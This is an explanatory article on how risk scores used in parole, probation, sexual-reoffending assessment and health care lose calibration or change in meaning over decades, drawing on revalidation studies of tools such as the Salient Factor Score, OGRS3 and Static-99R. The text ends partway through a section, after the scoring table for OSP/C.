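# How the meaning of risk scores changes over decades of use in justice, child welfare and health

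## What does a risk score say, and how can its meaning change?

A risk score is a number computed from recorded facts about a person to estimate the chance of a stated outcome within a stated time. Parole boards and probation services use risk scores to judge how likely someone is to offend again, child welfare agencies to decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, and hospitals to estimate a patient's chance of dying after an operation. Statisticians usually fit the formula once, using data on people from one place and period, and agencies may then apply it for decades. Meanwhile, laws, treatments, record systems and the people themselves change, and a score that once corresponded to a one-in-five chance of the outcome may later correspond to a one-in-nine chance. This is an example of drift, a change over time in the risk, or in the kind of outcome, that a given score stands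 for.

### How a score is built

Developers start from a development sample, a set of people whose outcomes they already know. They fix the outcome (a new arrest, say, or death in hospital) and a follow-up period, pick the risk factors, and let a statistical procedure find the weights that best reproduce who had the outcome and who did not. For a yes-or-no outcome the common choice is logistic regression. In the notation of Su, Jaki and colleagues, in *A review of statistical updating methods for clinical prediction models*, slightly simplified, it has the form

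log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of the outcome, the x's are the risk factors, the β's their weights, and α, the intercept, sets the general level of risk. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds; a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four. Because the weights add up on a logarithmic scale, each risk factor multiplies the odds. Take an invented score for rearrest within two years. It starts everyone at odds of 0.1, doubles them for a previous conviction and multiplies them by 1.25 for anyone under 25. A 22-year-old with a previous conviction comes out at 0.1 × 2 × 1.25 = 0.25, which is a risk of 20%. Many scores used in criminal justice replace the exact weights with whole points, and the user looks up the total in a table.

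In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed the US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score over five years. The score estimates a patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Its inputs include age, recent clinic visits and laboratory results such as albumin, a blood protein. Developers fitted version 2.5 to health records from 2016, which were already more than two years old when the agency began using it in January 2019.

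### Four readings of one number

People who receive a score can take it as a probability, a rank among other people, a risk band such as "high", or a cue for action. These readings diverge more easily than users tend to expect. For example, many different numbers can be attached to a single total on Static-99R, a points scale for people charged with or convicted of a sexual offence. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) publishes the scale's norms, which are tables that use a reference sample to give an outcome rate or a percentile for each score. For a score of 4, it gives the following.

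| Reading of a score of 4 | Value |
|---|---|
| Sexual reoffending within 5 years, routine samples | 9.2% |
| The same within 10 years | 13.9% |
| The same within 20 years (projected) | 17.2% |
| Sexual reoffending within 5 years, high-risk, high-need samples | 17.3% |
| Percentile | 79.6 |
| Risk relative to a person scoring 2 | 1.94 times |
| Risk band | IVa, "above average" |

The five-year probability nearly doubles depending on which reference sample is used, though nothing about the person has changed. The readings also go out of date at different times. In the 2021 edition, Helmus and colleagues introduced new five-year and ten-year rates for routine samples but kept the 2016 percentiles and risk ratios.

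COMPAS, a commercial assessment used by prisons, probation services and courts across the United States, reports risk mainly as a rank. Its maker, Northpointe, explains in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) that the software compares a person's raw total with those of a norm group and converts it into a decile from 1 to 10. A person in decile 4 scores higher than 30% of that group and lower than 60%. On the main risk scales, deciles 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe warns that deciles have only a relative meaning, but the word "low" appears on a printed bar chart without that warning. In a norm group full of very violent people, a low decile for violence would not indicate a low risk of violence.

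A 2014 study by Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues found that perceptions of an offender's risk changed depending on whether the same Static-99R result appeared as a category, a comparison with other offenders or a reoffending rate. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* discusses the study.

The last reading, the recommended action, depends on a cut-off, which is the score at which a rule or guideline calls for a different decision. A cut-off can be set on any of the other scales. A heart guideline may recommend treatment at a 20% probability, while a prison service may send the top tenth of scorers to intensive treatment. If risk falls for everyone, a probability cut-off on a correct score selects fewer people, while a top-tenth rule selects as many as before, though their risk is lower.

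### Calibration and discrimination

Whether a risk score deserves trust depends on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. If a score is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 people given a 10% risk will have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the score ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC, which in this use is also called the C-index. If each person with the outcome is paired with each person without it, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the person with the outcome has the higher score, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two people who reoffended had scores of 30% and 10%, and three who did not had scores of 20%, 5% and 5%. The reoffender has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so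 the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Dividing every score by ten would not change the ranking, so the AUC would still be 0.83, but the predicted risks would be far too low.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two formulas that ranked people about equally well by their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease but gave them different risks. In a test on two million British patients, the AUC, which measures ranking, was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for the NICE Framingham formula. The Framingham formula was therefore slightly better by AUC, even though the risks it gave were too high. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

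A quick check on calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the number the score predicted. If the predictions for 1,000 people add up to 200 outcomes and 130 occur, the ratio is 0.65, and the score overstates risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model of death in hospital from COVID-19, which had a pooled ratio of 0.65 when tested on patients from 16 countries. The paper's range for a new setting was 0.23 to 1.89, so the same model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur in one place and about half the true number in another.

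A ratio of 1 between observed and predicted totals can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a tool gives 100 people a risk of 10% and another 100 a risk of 30%, and 15 people in the first group and 25 in the second have the outcome. The predicted and observed totals are both 40, but the tool underestimated the risk in the first group and overestimated it in the second. Statisticians detect this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of the predictions is right and below 1 when they are too extreme, as they are here.

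Revalidation tests an existing score on newer cases without changing it, so it can show that the predicted probabilities are wrong but doesn't correct them. An agency might run a ten-year-old score on 2,000 recent releases and find 260 rearrests where it predicted 400, with the AUC still at 0.70. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities to fit newer data while keeping the risk factors and, in its simplest forms, the ranking. In this example, people who used to get a predicted risk of 20% would get one near 13%.

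### When the base rate moves

A risk score's meaning can change for several reasons even when its formula stays the same. The base rate (the share of a whole population that has the outcome) may change, or the case mix (the make-up of the scored population in terms of the score's own risk factors) may change. A risk factor's link with the outcome may weaken or strengthen. Staff may record the inputs differently, someone may redefine the outcome, or the norms may become outdated. Using the score may also alter what happens.

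As an example of the first of these, suppose a score puts people into two groups, with risks of 20% and 50%, and both figures are accurate. Later, the odds of the outcome halve for everyone. In the 20% group, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125, so the risk becomes 0.125 / 1.125, or 11.1%. In the 50% group, the odds fall from 1 to 0.5, so the risk becomes 33.3%.

| | Score of 20% | Score of 50% | Everyone |
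|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes before | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 400 | 400 of 1,400 |
| Outcomes after | 100 of 900 | 100 of 300 | 200 of 1,200 |
| True risk after | 11.1% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The order of the two groups has not changed, and the AUC is 0.65 in both periods. Van Amsterdam (2024) proves in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the AUC stays exactly the same, whatever happens to the base rate, if the mix of scores stays the same both among people with the outcome and among people without it. The table meets that condition because half of the people with the outcome drop out of each group. If the same 1,400 people had stayed in their groups and their odds of the outcome had halved, the AUC would have risen from 0.65 to 0.66, a change too small to notice.

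The old formula is no longer calibrated. It predicts 330 outcomes among the 1,200 people in the second period, but only 200 occur, a ratio of observed to predicted outcomes of 0.61. In this simple case, lowering the intercept by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, restores calibration.

Simulated and real scores show much the same pattern as the arithmetic. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, a model that was never updated kept about the same C-index as the updated ones as event rates fell, but its calibration intercept moved further from zero at every step. Van Calster and colleagues cite models of acute kidney injury fitted to patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003. Up to 2012, the AUC stayed at around 0.75, but the rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% and the models increasingly overstated the risk.

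### When the mix of people moves

A falling base rate does not by itself show that a score has gone wrong. Imagine a clinic with 800 patients at a 10% risk and 200 at 40%, all correctly scored. The expected number of outcomes is 160, a base rate of 16%. Ten years later, the clinic has 950 patients at 10% and 50 at 40%, so the expected number is 115, or 11.5%. If the risk within each group has not changed, the observed outcomes match the expected ones, and calibration is still perfect even though the base rate has fallen by more than a quarter. The AUC drops from 0.68 to 0.57, because patients with more similar risks are harder to rank.

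Van Amsterdam also proves that when a score predicts a future outcome from its causes, a change in case mix alone leaves a perfectly calibrated score calibrated, though its AUC can change. For diagnostic scores, which infer a disease from its symptoms, the AUC stays the same but calibration can change. A test of 104 cardiovascular models on new patients, described by Van Calster and colleagues, partly supports this. The median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of that fall came from the new patients being more similar to one another. The drop in AUC that often alarms evaluators may therefore not be due to a fault in the formula.

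However, the theorem depends on a strong condition, that the risk of people with the same recorded facts stays the same. This will not be true if the mix of people also changes in ways the score does not record. For example, if judges begin to divert lower-risk defendants because they have family support, which the form does not record, the defendants who remain at each score will be riskier than earlier defendants with the same score.

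Results for the CAN score show how to tell the two situations apart. Among veterans scored at the end of 2016, the average predicted risk was 3.7%, and 3.8% had the outcome. Among those scored at the end of 2020, the average prediction was again 3.7%, but only 3.0% had the outcome. The average risk was the same as far as the inputs could measure it, but the ratio of observed to expected outcomes fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8. Most of the drop coincided with the pandemic, when many people stayed away from hospitals.

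The agency reports CAN scores as percentiles from 0 to 99, which also hides the change. A tenth of veterans always score at the 90th percentile or above, however healthy or ill veterans are as a whole. Kolla and colleagues found that the share of this top tenth who were later admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while the AUC remained stable.

A person's percentile can also change while their risk stays the same. A man on probation might have a 20% chance of rearrest within two years and be at the 80th percentile, meaning that 80 of every 100 people on the caseload have a lower risk. Over the next decade the others become riskier, perhaps because the courts have stopped using probation for minor offences, and now only 55 in 100 have a lower risk than his. Ranked against the current caseload, he has dropped to the 55th percentile and from high to medium on the COMPAS bands, although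 his own risk is still 20%. If the agency had kept the old norm group, he would still be rated "high", but that rating would misstate his rank in the current caseload.

### When the weights go stale

In the cases so far, each risk factor kept its weight, but the weights can also stop fitting later generations. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, using data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They fitted models of arrest between the ages of 17 and 24 to people born from 1979 to 1988, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s, who came of age when arrests were far less common. A simple model with standard risk factors, such as sex, self-control and family poverty, overpredicted arrest in the younger group by about 89%, and a model with 35 factors overpredicted it by 56%.

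The ranking of people by risk also changed. When Montana and colleagues fitted the same kinds of model to the younger group, on average only 53% of the people in the old model's riskiest quarter were also in the new model's riskiest quarter. Lowering the intercept cannot correct the ranking. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each model used only a few hundred people. The sample was also drawn from the general public rather than from defendants assessed with COMPAS. But the overprediction is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

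However, a score can still work well after the associations between individual risk factors and the outcome have changed considerably. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes "level drift", in which only the general level of risk changes, from "structural drift", in which the weights of the risk factors change. After adjustment for the other factors, 15 of 37 associations with death differed between the earlier and later years. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the fitted model kept its ability to rank patients by risk and a calibration slope near 1, and mainly needed a new intercept. A change in one risk factor is therefore a reason to test the whole score, but is not enough to determine how much of the score needs rebuilding.

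### When the records, the outcome or the norms change

A formula uses only what staff enter. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, collect examples from medicine. When American insurers and hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes, one in six diagnostic categories abruptly rose or fell by more than 20% in claims covering more than 18 million adults, although no epidemic had started or stopped. Newer blood tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, turn positive in many conditions besides heart attacks, so a positive result is weaker evidence of a heart attack than it used to be. Improved recording can also make a score less accurate. If a form starts recording previous illnesses that clerks used to miss, patients get more points than equally ill patients did in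 the development sample, and their predicted risk rises with no change in their health.

A change in how the outcome is defined is harder to spot because the label often stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues describe how recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the reported death rate among these patients fell, when Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, introduced new billing codes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A score for "death from sepsis" would then have seemed to overstate risk, mainly because milder cases were now included. In criminal justice the outcome is usually an arrest or a conviction, so a change in policing or charging can change the rate even if people's behaviour stays the same. Proven reoffending counts only offences that led to a conviction or caution, so it omits undetected crime.

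Norms become outdated even when the formula and the records stay the same. The COMPAS norm group came from assessments made between January 2004 and November 2005, and Northpointe's 2012 guide still used it. A draft from Wisconsin's corrections department, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, compared the state's own 2012 and 2013 assessments with that group. People under supervision in the community scored lower than the norm group and prisoners scored higher, because the norm group mixed probationers, parolees, prisoners and jail inmates. The draft recommended ranking people in Wisconsin against others in Wisconsin and adding new cases every August. That would keep the comparison local and recent, but the same raw total could fall in a different decile from one year to the next. Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* call the reoffending rates published in 2003 for the tool's predecessor,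 Static-99, "outdated and obsolete" and tell evaluators not to report them.

Finally, a score's predictions can turn out wrong because people act on them. If a hospital gives extra care to 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, and ten have the outcome rather than 20, the score may have been wrong, or the care may have prevented the other ten cases. The hospital cannot tell which from the outcomes alone.

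## How have parole and probation scores held up since the 1970s?

The best documented parole and probation scores still rank people well, but their predicted reoffending rates have been less consistently accurate. The Salient Factor Score has the longest record. The United States Board of Parole (now the U.S. Parole Commission) adopted it in 1973 to help decide when to release federal prisoners, and researchers retested it several times over three decades. The risk factors, the outcome and the follow-up period changed between tests, so the results are better evidence of how well the score ranks people than of whether its predicted rates stayed accurate. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice was still using a formula fitted to people from early 2002 when it published a direct comparison of predicted and actual reoffending rates in 2024.

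### The Salient Factor Score

Hoffman and Beck (1974, *Parole Decision-Making*) started building the score with data on 902 people, a quarter of those who left federal prison in the first half of 1970. Clerks coded more than sixty facts about each person and recorded what happened in the two years after release. The outcome was unfavourable if the person received a new sentence of 60 days or more, went back to prison for breaking parole conditions, or absconded and was still at large. Hoffman and Beck checked 66 variables against this outcome and kept nine. They discarded some that predicted well, such as arrests that had not led to a conviction, because using them to decide parole raised ethical problems.

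Previous convictions and previous imprisonment each give 0, 1 or 2 points. The other seven items give 0 or 1: age at first commitment to custody, car theft, parole revocation, drug use, schooling, employment and living arrangements. Totals run from 0 to 11, and unlike in most risk scores, a higher total means lower risk. Hoffman and Beck preferred whole points to fitted weights because earlier comparisons had found that elaborate methods did better on the first sample but lost more accuracy when applied to new people.

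They then scored another 1,581 people who left prison in 1970.

| Category | Score | Favourable outcome, first sample | Favourable outcome, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0–3 | 49.8% | 55.4% |
| Fair | 4–5 | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| Good | 6–8 | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| Very good | 9–11 | 93.0% | 91.2% |

The risk groups kept their order in the new sample, where the AUC works out at 0.66. But the "fair" group did nearly eight points better than the first sample had suggested. Drift can't explain that gap, because everyone had left prison in the same year. It could have arisen by chance, since the groups had only a few hundred people, or because items were chosen partly for how well they worked in the first sample. Comparisons across decades should allow for differences at least this large before attributing them to drift.

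The Board combined the four categories with six levels of offence severity in a grid that gave the customary time to serve for each combination. Examiners could override the score if they explained why in writing. The version that went into use differed slightly from the one Hoffman and Beck had tested. The tested drug item counted any use of opiates or barbiturates, while the final one counted dependence on heroin, cocaine or barbiturates.

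### Later tests and later versions

Hoffman and Beck warned that any such tool "must be periodically tested" because the people it applies to might change. Researchers next tested the score on 1,260 people who left prison in 1976. They followed them for one year and used a stricter definition of success, which required no new arrest and no warrant for a parole violation. Within each score group, the share who succeeded was about the same as among people released from 1970 to 1972. This is the best evidence that a given score kept its meaning, but it covers only a few years and selected metropolitan areas, and nearly half of the 1976 sample was not randomly chosen.

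Later studies mostly tested whether the score still ranked people by risk. Hoffman and Beck (1985), in *Recidivism Among Released Federal Prisoners*, followed people for five years and counted only new prison sentences of more than a year. The score still predicted who would receive one. By 1994, researchers had also tested the 1981 version on people released in 1970–72, 1978 and 1987, following each group for three years, and it still separated people by risk.

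The Commission kept revising the score. In 1977 it cut the score to seven items, dropping schooling and living arrangements. The next version, SFS 81, took effect in August 1981 and relied more heavily on criminal records. Congress then abolished parole for federal offences committed from November 1987 onwards, which left the Commission with a closed group of prisoners it could still release, and that group grew older every year. Their average age had reached 43 when a notice in the Federal Register (1995) proposed an extra item for age.

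The Commission tested the proposal on more than 1,000 people released in 1987. It moved about 5% of them into a better risk category and raised the Mean Cost Rating, an older measure of ranking, from 0.54 to 0.56. The Mean Cost Rating is twice the AUC minus one, so the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.78. The U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners* (1995) made the change final. The new version, SFS–95, gave a point to certain prisoners who were 41 or older when their current offence began.

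The rise in AUC from 0.66 in 1974 to 0.77 does not reflect better design alone, because the two figures are based on different items and different people. A caseload with a wider spread of risks is also easier to rank, as the clinic example in the previous section showed.

The Commission's last major revision, SFS 98, dropped the drug item and gave more weight to earlier commitments and to age. By then, the Commission had removed five of the nine original items: car theft, drug use, schooling, employment and living arrangements. The maximum score had fallen from 11 to 10. A Salient Factor Score of 6 in 1998 was therefore based on different facts from a Salient Factor Score of 6 in 1973. The U.S. Parole Commission (2002) did not remove the words "salient factor score 1981" from its guidelines table until November 2002.

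Most of federal parole has ended, but the rules for prisoners from the District of Columbia still direct the Commission to use the score, according to a copy last checked for updates in February 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes regulations.

### A sentencing score built from borrowed parts

The score remained influential after parole ended. In 1987, the US Sentencing Commission wrote its first guidelines for federal judges, which used a Criminal History Category to measure a defendant's record. The category adds points for each earlier sentence, more for longer ones, and further points if the person offended while under supervision or soon after leaving custody.

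The Sentencing Commission adapted several elements of the Salient Factor Score for its criminal history category and took an item on violence from another scale. It did not fit the category to its own data because it lacked the time and resources to test a new measure, as Maxfield, Harer and colleagues (2005) explain in *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category*. It relied instead on "indirect evidence" that the borrowed items would keep their predictive power. The Commission also wanted the category to reflect how much punishment a person deserved, and it left out age and drug use for policy reasons.

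Harer (1994) later tested both scores in *Recidivism Among Federal Prison Releases in 1987*. Maxfield and colleagues then tested them on 6,062 US citizens sentenced in the 1992 fiscal year. They followed each person for two years in the community and counted a new conviction, an arrest with no recorded result, or a revocation of supervision as failure. The AUC was 0.73 for the Salient Factor Score and 0.70 for the Criminal History Category. The borrowed item on violence did not significantly improve prediction. When the researchers added a trial item for age to the Criminal History Category, the difference between the scores was no longer significant, so leaving out age probably reduced accuracy more than the borrowing did.

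The parole score also had a weak item. In 1970, 80.9% of people with no previous imprisonment had a favourable outcome, compared with 56.6% of those who had been in custody three or more times. In the 1992 group, the total score still ranked people well, but the item for previous commitments of more than 30 days made no significant contribution after accounting for the other items, and its weight had the wrong sign. Maxfield and colleagues suspected that the item overlapped with another that counts commitments.

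This test was limited to people sentenced under the new guidelines, whose release dates no longer depended on the parole score. It excluded nearly 15% of the original sample, who had died, were still in prison or had not yet spent two years in the community. People with long sentences and serious records were overrepresented among those excluded. The AUC also does not show whether the failure rate at each score had changed since the 1970s.

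### OGRS3 and the 2024 revalidation

The evidence on calibration is much better in England and Wales. Probation staff there use the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) to estimate the chance of proven reoffending within one and two years. They scored the first version by hand in the 1990s, and a second followed in 2000. The third, OGRS3, uses only facts that can't be deliberately changed during a sentence, such as age, sex, current offence and criminal history. Its developers fitted it to a cohort from January to March 2002.

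A successor, OGRS4, has existed since 2009. The Ministry of Justice fitted it to data on people from 2005 to 2008 but never put it into practice because of pressure on resources, according to *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024). The Ministry does use OGRS4 in its official reoffending statistics.

Craik and colleagues tested OGRS3, both parts of OGRS4 (one for all reoffending, one for violence) and several other scores. Their main group was 81,258 people who started a community sentence or left prison on licence in the second half of 2018. If someone had more than one start in that period, the researchers picked one at random. They then searched police records for offences committed within two years that led to a conviction or caution.

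The technical appendix to the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024) compares OGRS3 predictions with outcomes for 77,870 people. OGRS3 predicted that 50.32% of them (about 39,200) would reoffend, and 46.49% (about 36,200) did, an overprediction of 3.82 points before rounding. The C-index was 0.736, which Craik and colleagues class as good. In the whole group, which included people outside this comparison, 45.07% reoffended.

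To judge whether such a gap matters, they divided the actual odds of reoffending by the predicted odds:

odds ratio = [a / (1 − a)] / [p / (1 − p)]

where a is the actual rate and p the predicted rate. For OGRS3 the actual odds were 0.869 and the predicted odds 1.013, a ratio of 0.86. The study sorts these ratios into five bands.

| Label | Odds ratio | Actual rate if the score predicts 50% |
|---|---|---|
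| Well calibrated | 0.801–1.249 | 44.4–55.6% |
| Small miscalibration | 0.667–0.800 or 1.250–1.499 | 40.0–44.4% or 55.6–60.0% |
| Moderate | 0.572–0.666 or 1.500–1.749 | 36.4–40.0% or 60.0–63.6% |
| Large | 0.501–0.571 or 1.750–1.999 | 33.3–36.4% or 63.6–66.7% |
| Very large | 0.500 or less, or 2.000 or more | 33.3% or less, or 66.7% or more |

Odds suit this purpose because a gap of one percentage point matters much more when the predicted rate is 1% than when it is 50%. The bands are fairly wide in the middle of the range, where a score can overstate reoffending by more than five percentage points and still count as well calibrated. A score also counts as well calibrated whenever the gap is not statistically significant, which can happen simply because a group has too few people to establish a difference.

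By this standard, OGRS3 was well calibrated overall, as were most of the other scores in use. The main exceptions were two sexual reoffending scores, which predicted too few offences. OVP1, a violent reoffending score fitted to people from 2002 to 2004, predicted a rate of 36.91%, and the actual rate was 36.68%.

OGRS3 was less accurate for some people than its overall figure suggests. More than half of the group had a full assessment, in which staff record needs such as housing, work and alcohol misuse. For these people, OGRS3 overpredicted reoffending by only 1.05 percentage points. The Ministry's totals imply that, among the roughly 34,600 people without a full assessment, OGRS3 predicted that 40.2% would reoffend and 32.9% did. On the study's own scale, a gap of 7.3 points at that level is a small miscalibration.

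The same difference appears among people with low scores. In the lowest OGRS3 band, the predicted reoffending rate was about 14% for people with and without a full assessment. The actual rate was 16.9% for those with one and 11.7% for those without. Staff are more likely to assess people with serious or prolific records. OGRS3 already counts criminal history, so the decision to assess someone must also reflect things that OGRS3 does not record. If probation services changed who gets a full assessment, a score recalibrated only on assessed people would become inaccurate again.

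### How much of the error is drift?

Sixteen years of falling reoffending may not explain the 3.82-point overprediction. OGRS4/G, the part of the newer OGRS4 formula that covers all reoffending, was based on more recent data but overpredicted by more, at 4.90 points.

Differences in method probably account for some of this. The developers of OGRS4 counted every court appearance or release, which gave more weight to people who reoffended frequently. Craik and colleagues chose only one per person, which reduced that weight and lowered the measured rate. But they also waited about two years after the follow-up for convictions to come through, which would have raised the measured rate if OGRS4's developers had a shorter wait.

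The pandemic may also have made older scores look too high by reducing opportunities to offend. Craik and colleagues chose people from 2018 to avoid the effects of lockdowns and court backlogs. But everyone's two-year follow-up began in the second half of 2018, so it included between three and nine months after the first lockdown began in March 2020.

### People part-way through supervision

OGRS3 did much worse on people who had already spent time under supervision. This second group was the whole probation caseload on 30 June 2018, or 189,097 people. OGRS3 predicted that 44.5% would reoffend in the next two years, and 32.8% did. The odds ratio was 0.61, a moderate miscalibration.

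| OGRS3 band | New starts: predicted | New starts: actual | Caseload: predicted | Caseload: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–24%) | 14.2% | 13.5% | 13.4% | 9.2% |
| Medium (25–49%) | 37.2% | 32.3% | 37.1% | 23.5% |
| High (50–74%) | 62.5% | 56.2% | 62.0% | 44.9% |
| Very high (75–89%) | 81.7% | 78.9% | 81.3% | 67.9% |
| Prolific (90–100%) | 92.3% | 90.4% | 92.1% | 83.5% |

Among new starts, the actual reoffending rate in every OGRS3 risk band fell within that band's limits. In the caseload, the actual rate in every band above "low" fell within the limits of the band below, so people in the "high" band reoffended at a "medium" rate.

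The reason is offence-free time, the number of months a person has spent in the community without a proven reoffence. OGRS3 does not take it into account. Suppose a score gives 100 people a 50% risk of reoffending over two years, but the true risk is 80% for half of them and 20% for the other half. If each person's risk is steady, about 22 of the higher-risk half and 45 of the lower-risk half will still be offence-free after one year. Their average risk over the next two years is 40%. The average has fallen because most of the higher-risk people have reoffended and left the group, even though nobody's own risk has changed. In reality, some people also find work or settle down, which lowers the rate further.

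The Ministry's figures show the effect building up month by month.

| Months without a reoffence | Actual rate | OGRS3 overprediction | OGRS4/G overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 44.0% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 3 to 5 | 38.0% | 9.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 to 11 | 32.5% | 12.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 12 or more | 20.4% | 17.8 points | 7.4 points |

OGRS4/G lowers its prediction with each offence-free month, and its error stayed roughly level for the first year. OGRS3 ranked people less accurately as their offence-free time increased.

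Both groups date from 2018 and the formula is identical, so the extra error comes from when the score is used. At the time of the study, staff calculated OGRS3 when a person entered the community, which is the use it is suited to. Problems would arise if a manager used the original scores a year later to decide whose supervision to reduce. Craik and colleagues recommend that any new score account for offence-free time, or that the Ministry start using the existing ones that do.

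### Cohort bias

OGRS3's error among new starts was modest, and much smaller than the errors in Chicago described in the previous section, where models fitted to an older group overpredicted a younger group's arrests by as much as 89%. Montana and colleagues call the Chicago problem cohort bias, an error that arises because people born at different times grow up in different social conditions.

The 89% comes from the slope of a line relating actual arrest rates to predicted ones, which would be 1 with perfect calibration. For the simple model, the slope was 0.97 in the older group and 0.53 in the younger one, where a prediction of 40% corresponded to an actual rate of about 21%. The AUC fell less, from 0.73 to 0.67. In the model with 35 risk factors, the AUC fell only from 0.73 to 0.71, but its predictions were still far too high.

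The overprediction appeared in all three racial and ethnic groups that the researchers examined. It also remained when they excluded drug arrests, which depend heavily on police discretion. Earlier work on the same data attributed about half of the difference between the cohorts to changes in behaviour and about half to changes in policing.

If only the general level of arrests had fallen, lowering the model's intercept would have fixed the problem. To check, Montana and colleagues fitted the simple model separately to each group. The intercept fell from −0.77 to −1.70, and the weights for being male and for low self-control hardly changed. But having a first-generation immigrant caregiver went from lowering the predicted risk (a weight of −0.50) to raising it (+0.45), and the weight for having a single caregiver rose from 0.16 to 0.68.

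If two young people differ only in whether their caregiver is a first-generation immigrant, the old formula scores the one with the immigrant caregiver lower, and the new formula scores that person higher. Changing the intercept moves both predictions in the same direction, so it cannot reverse their order.

The individual weights are less reliable than the general finding, because which ones shifted depended on how the researchers set up the model. The average overlap of 53% between the old and new models' riskiest quarters may also partly reflect chance. Montana and colleagues argue that it reflects cohort bias, since different methods fitted to the older group agreed on 65% to 98% of its riskiest quarter. But those methods were all fitted to data on the same people. A fairer comparison would be between two models fitted to separate samples from one cohort, which by chance alone would disagree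 more than those methods did.

### Why OGRS3 seems more stable

Part of the explanation is that the Chicago models predict arrest in the general public, while OGRS3 predicts reoffending among people a court has already sentenced. Most major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds from the 1990s, so many fewer young people entered the justice system. Those who did may have been as likely to reoffend as their predecessors.

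Using criminal records probably also helps scores stay accurate. When arrests and convictions become rarer, people build up shorter records, and a score based on those records falls without anyone changing its formula. A score based on family poverty or self-control doesn't adjust this way. The Chicago data offer some support for this. When Montana and colleagues added arrests at ages 17 and 18 to their models and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, overprediction fell to about 67% in the simple model and from 56% to 35% in the larger one. Those errors are still far larger than OGRS3's, so criminal records can be only part of the explanation.

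OGRS3's good C-index does not rule out changes in the weights that would fit best. Craik and colleagues tested existing formulas without fitting a new one to the people from 2018, so their results don't show how many people a refitted score would move to a different band. The errors by age suggest that it might move some. OGRS3 overpredicted reoffending by 6.1 points among people aged 25 to 29 but underpredicted it by 2.0 points among those in their fifties. Age weights that had become outdated since 2002 would produce this pattern, but so would a formula that never handled age well. OGRS4/G, fitted only a few years later, overpredicted in both groups, by 6.0 points in the younger and 4.7 in the older.

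## What happened to sexual reoffending scores when laws and reoffending rates changed?

The 2024 revalidation of risk scores in England and Wales found its largest calibration errors in two scores for sexual reoffending, both of which underestimated risk. One of them, OSP/C, did so mainly because the outcome had changed. Parliament had created new offences, often committed online, and probation staff counted them as contact offences in a formula fitted to older crimes. Static-99R, the North American points scale, has continued to rank people fairly well, but its developers have replaced the reoffending rates attached to each score several times since 1999, and those rates still depend heavily on which reference sample an evaluator picks.

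### How OSP/C works

His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) began using the OASys Sexual reoffending Predictor in 2021. OASys, the Offender Assessment System, is the service's standard assessment. One part of the predictor, OSP/C, estimates a man's chance of proven contact sexual reoffending within two years, and the other, OSP/I, does the same for offences involving indecent images of children. Staff calculate them only for men with a sexual offence on record, because few women have such a record and those who do rarely reoffend. *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending* (Emeagi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers built and validated both parts on data from the early 2000s. The formulas were therefore well over a decade out of date when they entered use.

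The technical appendix to the Ministry of Justice's *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending* (2024) gives the full scoring rules for OSP/C. In these rules, a "sanction" is a day on which a man received one or more convictions or cautions.

| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Sanctions for contact offences against adults | 5 each, up to 15 |
| Sanctions for contact offences against children | 3 each, up to 9 |
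| Sanctions for other non-contact offences, such as exposure | 2 each, up to 6 |
| Age at the start of the follow-up | 14 at ages 18 to 20, then 1 fewer every three years, to 0 at 60 |
| Age at last sexual sanction | 0 under 16, 5 at 16 or 17, 10 from 18 |
| Any previous criminal history | 6 |
| Current contact offence against a stranger | 4 |

Totals run from 0 to 64. Up to 21 points is low risk, 22 to 29 medium, 30 to 35 high, and 36 or more very high. Under OSP/I, men with two or more sanctions for indecent images are high risk, men with one are medium, and the rest are low.

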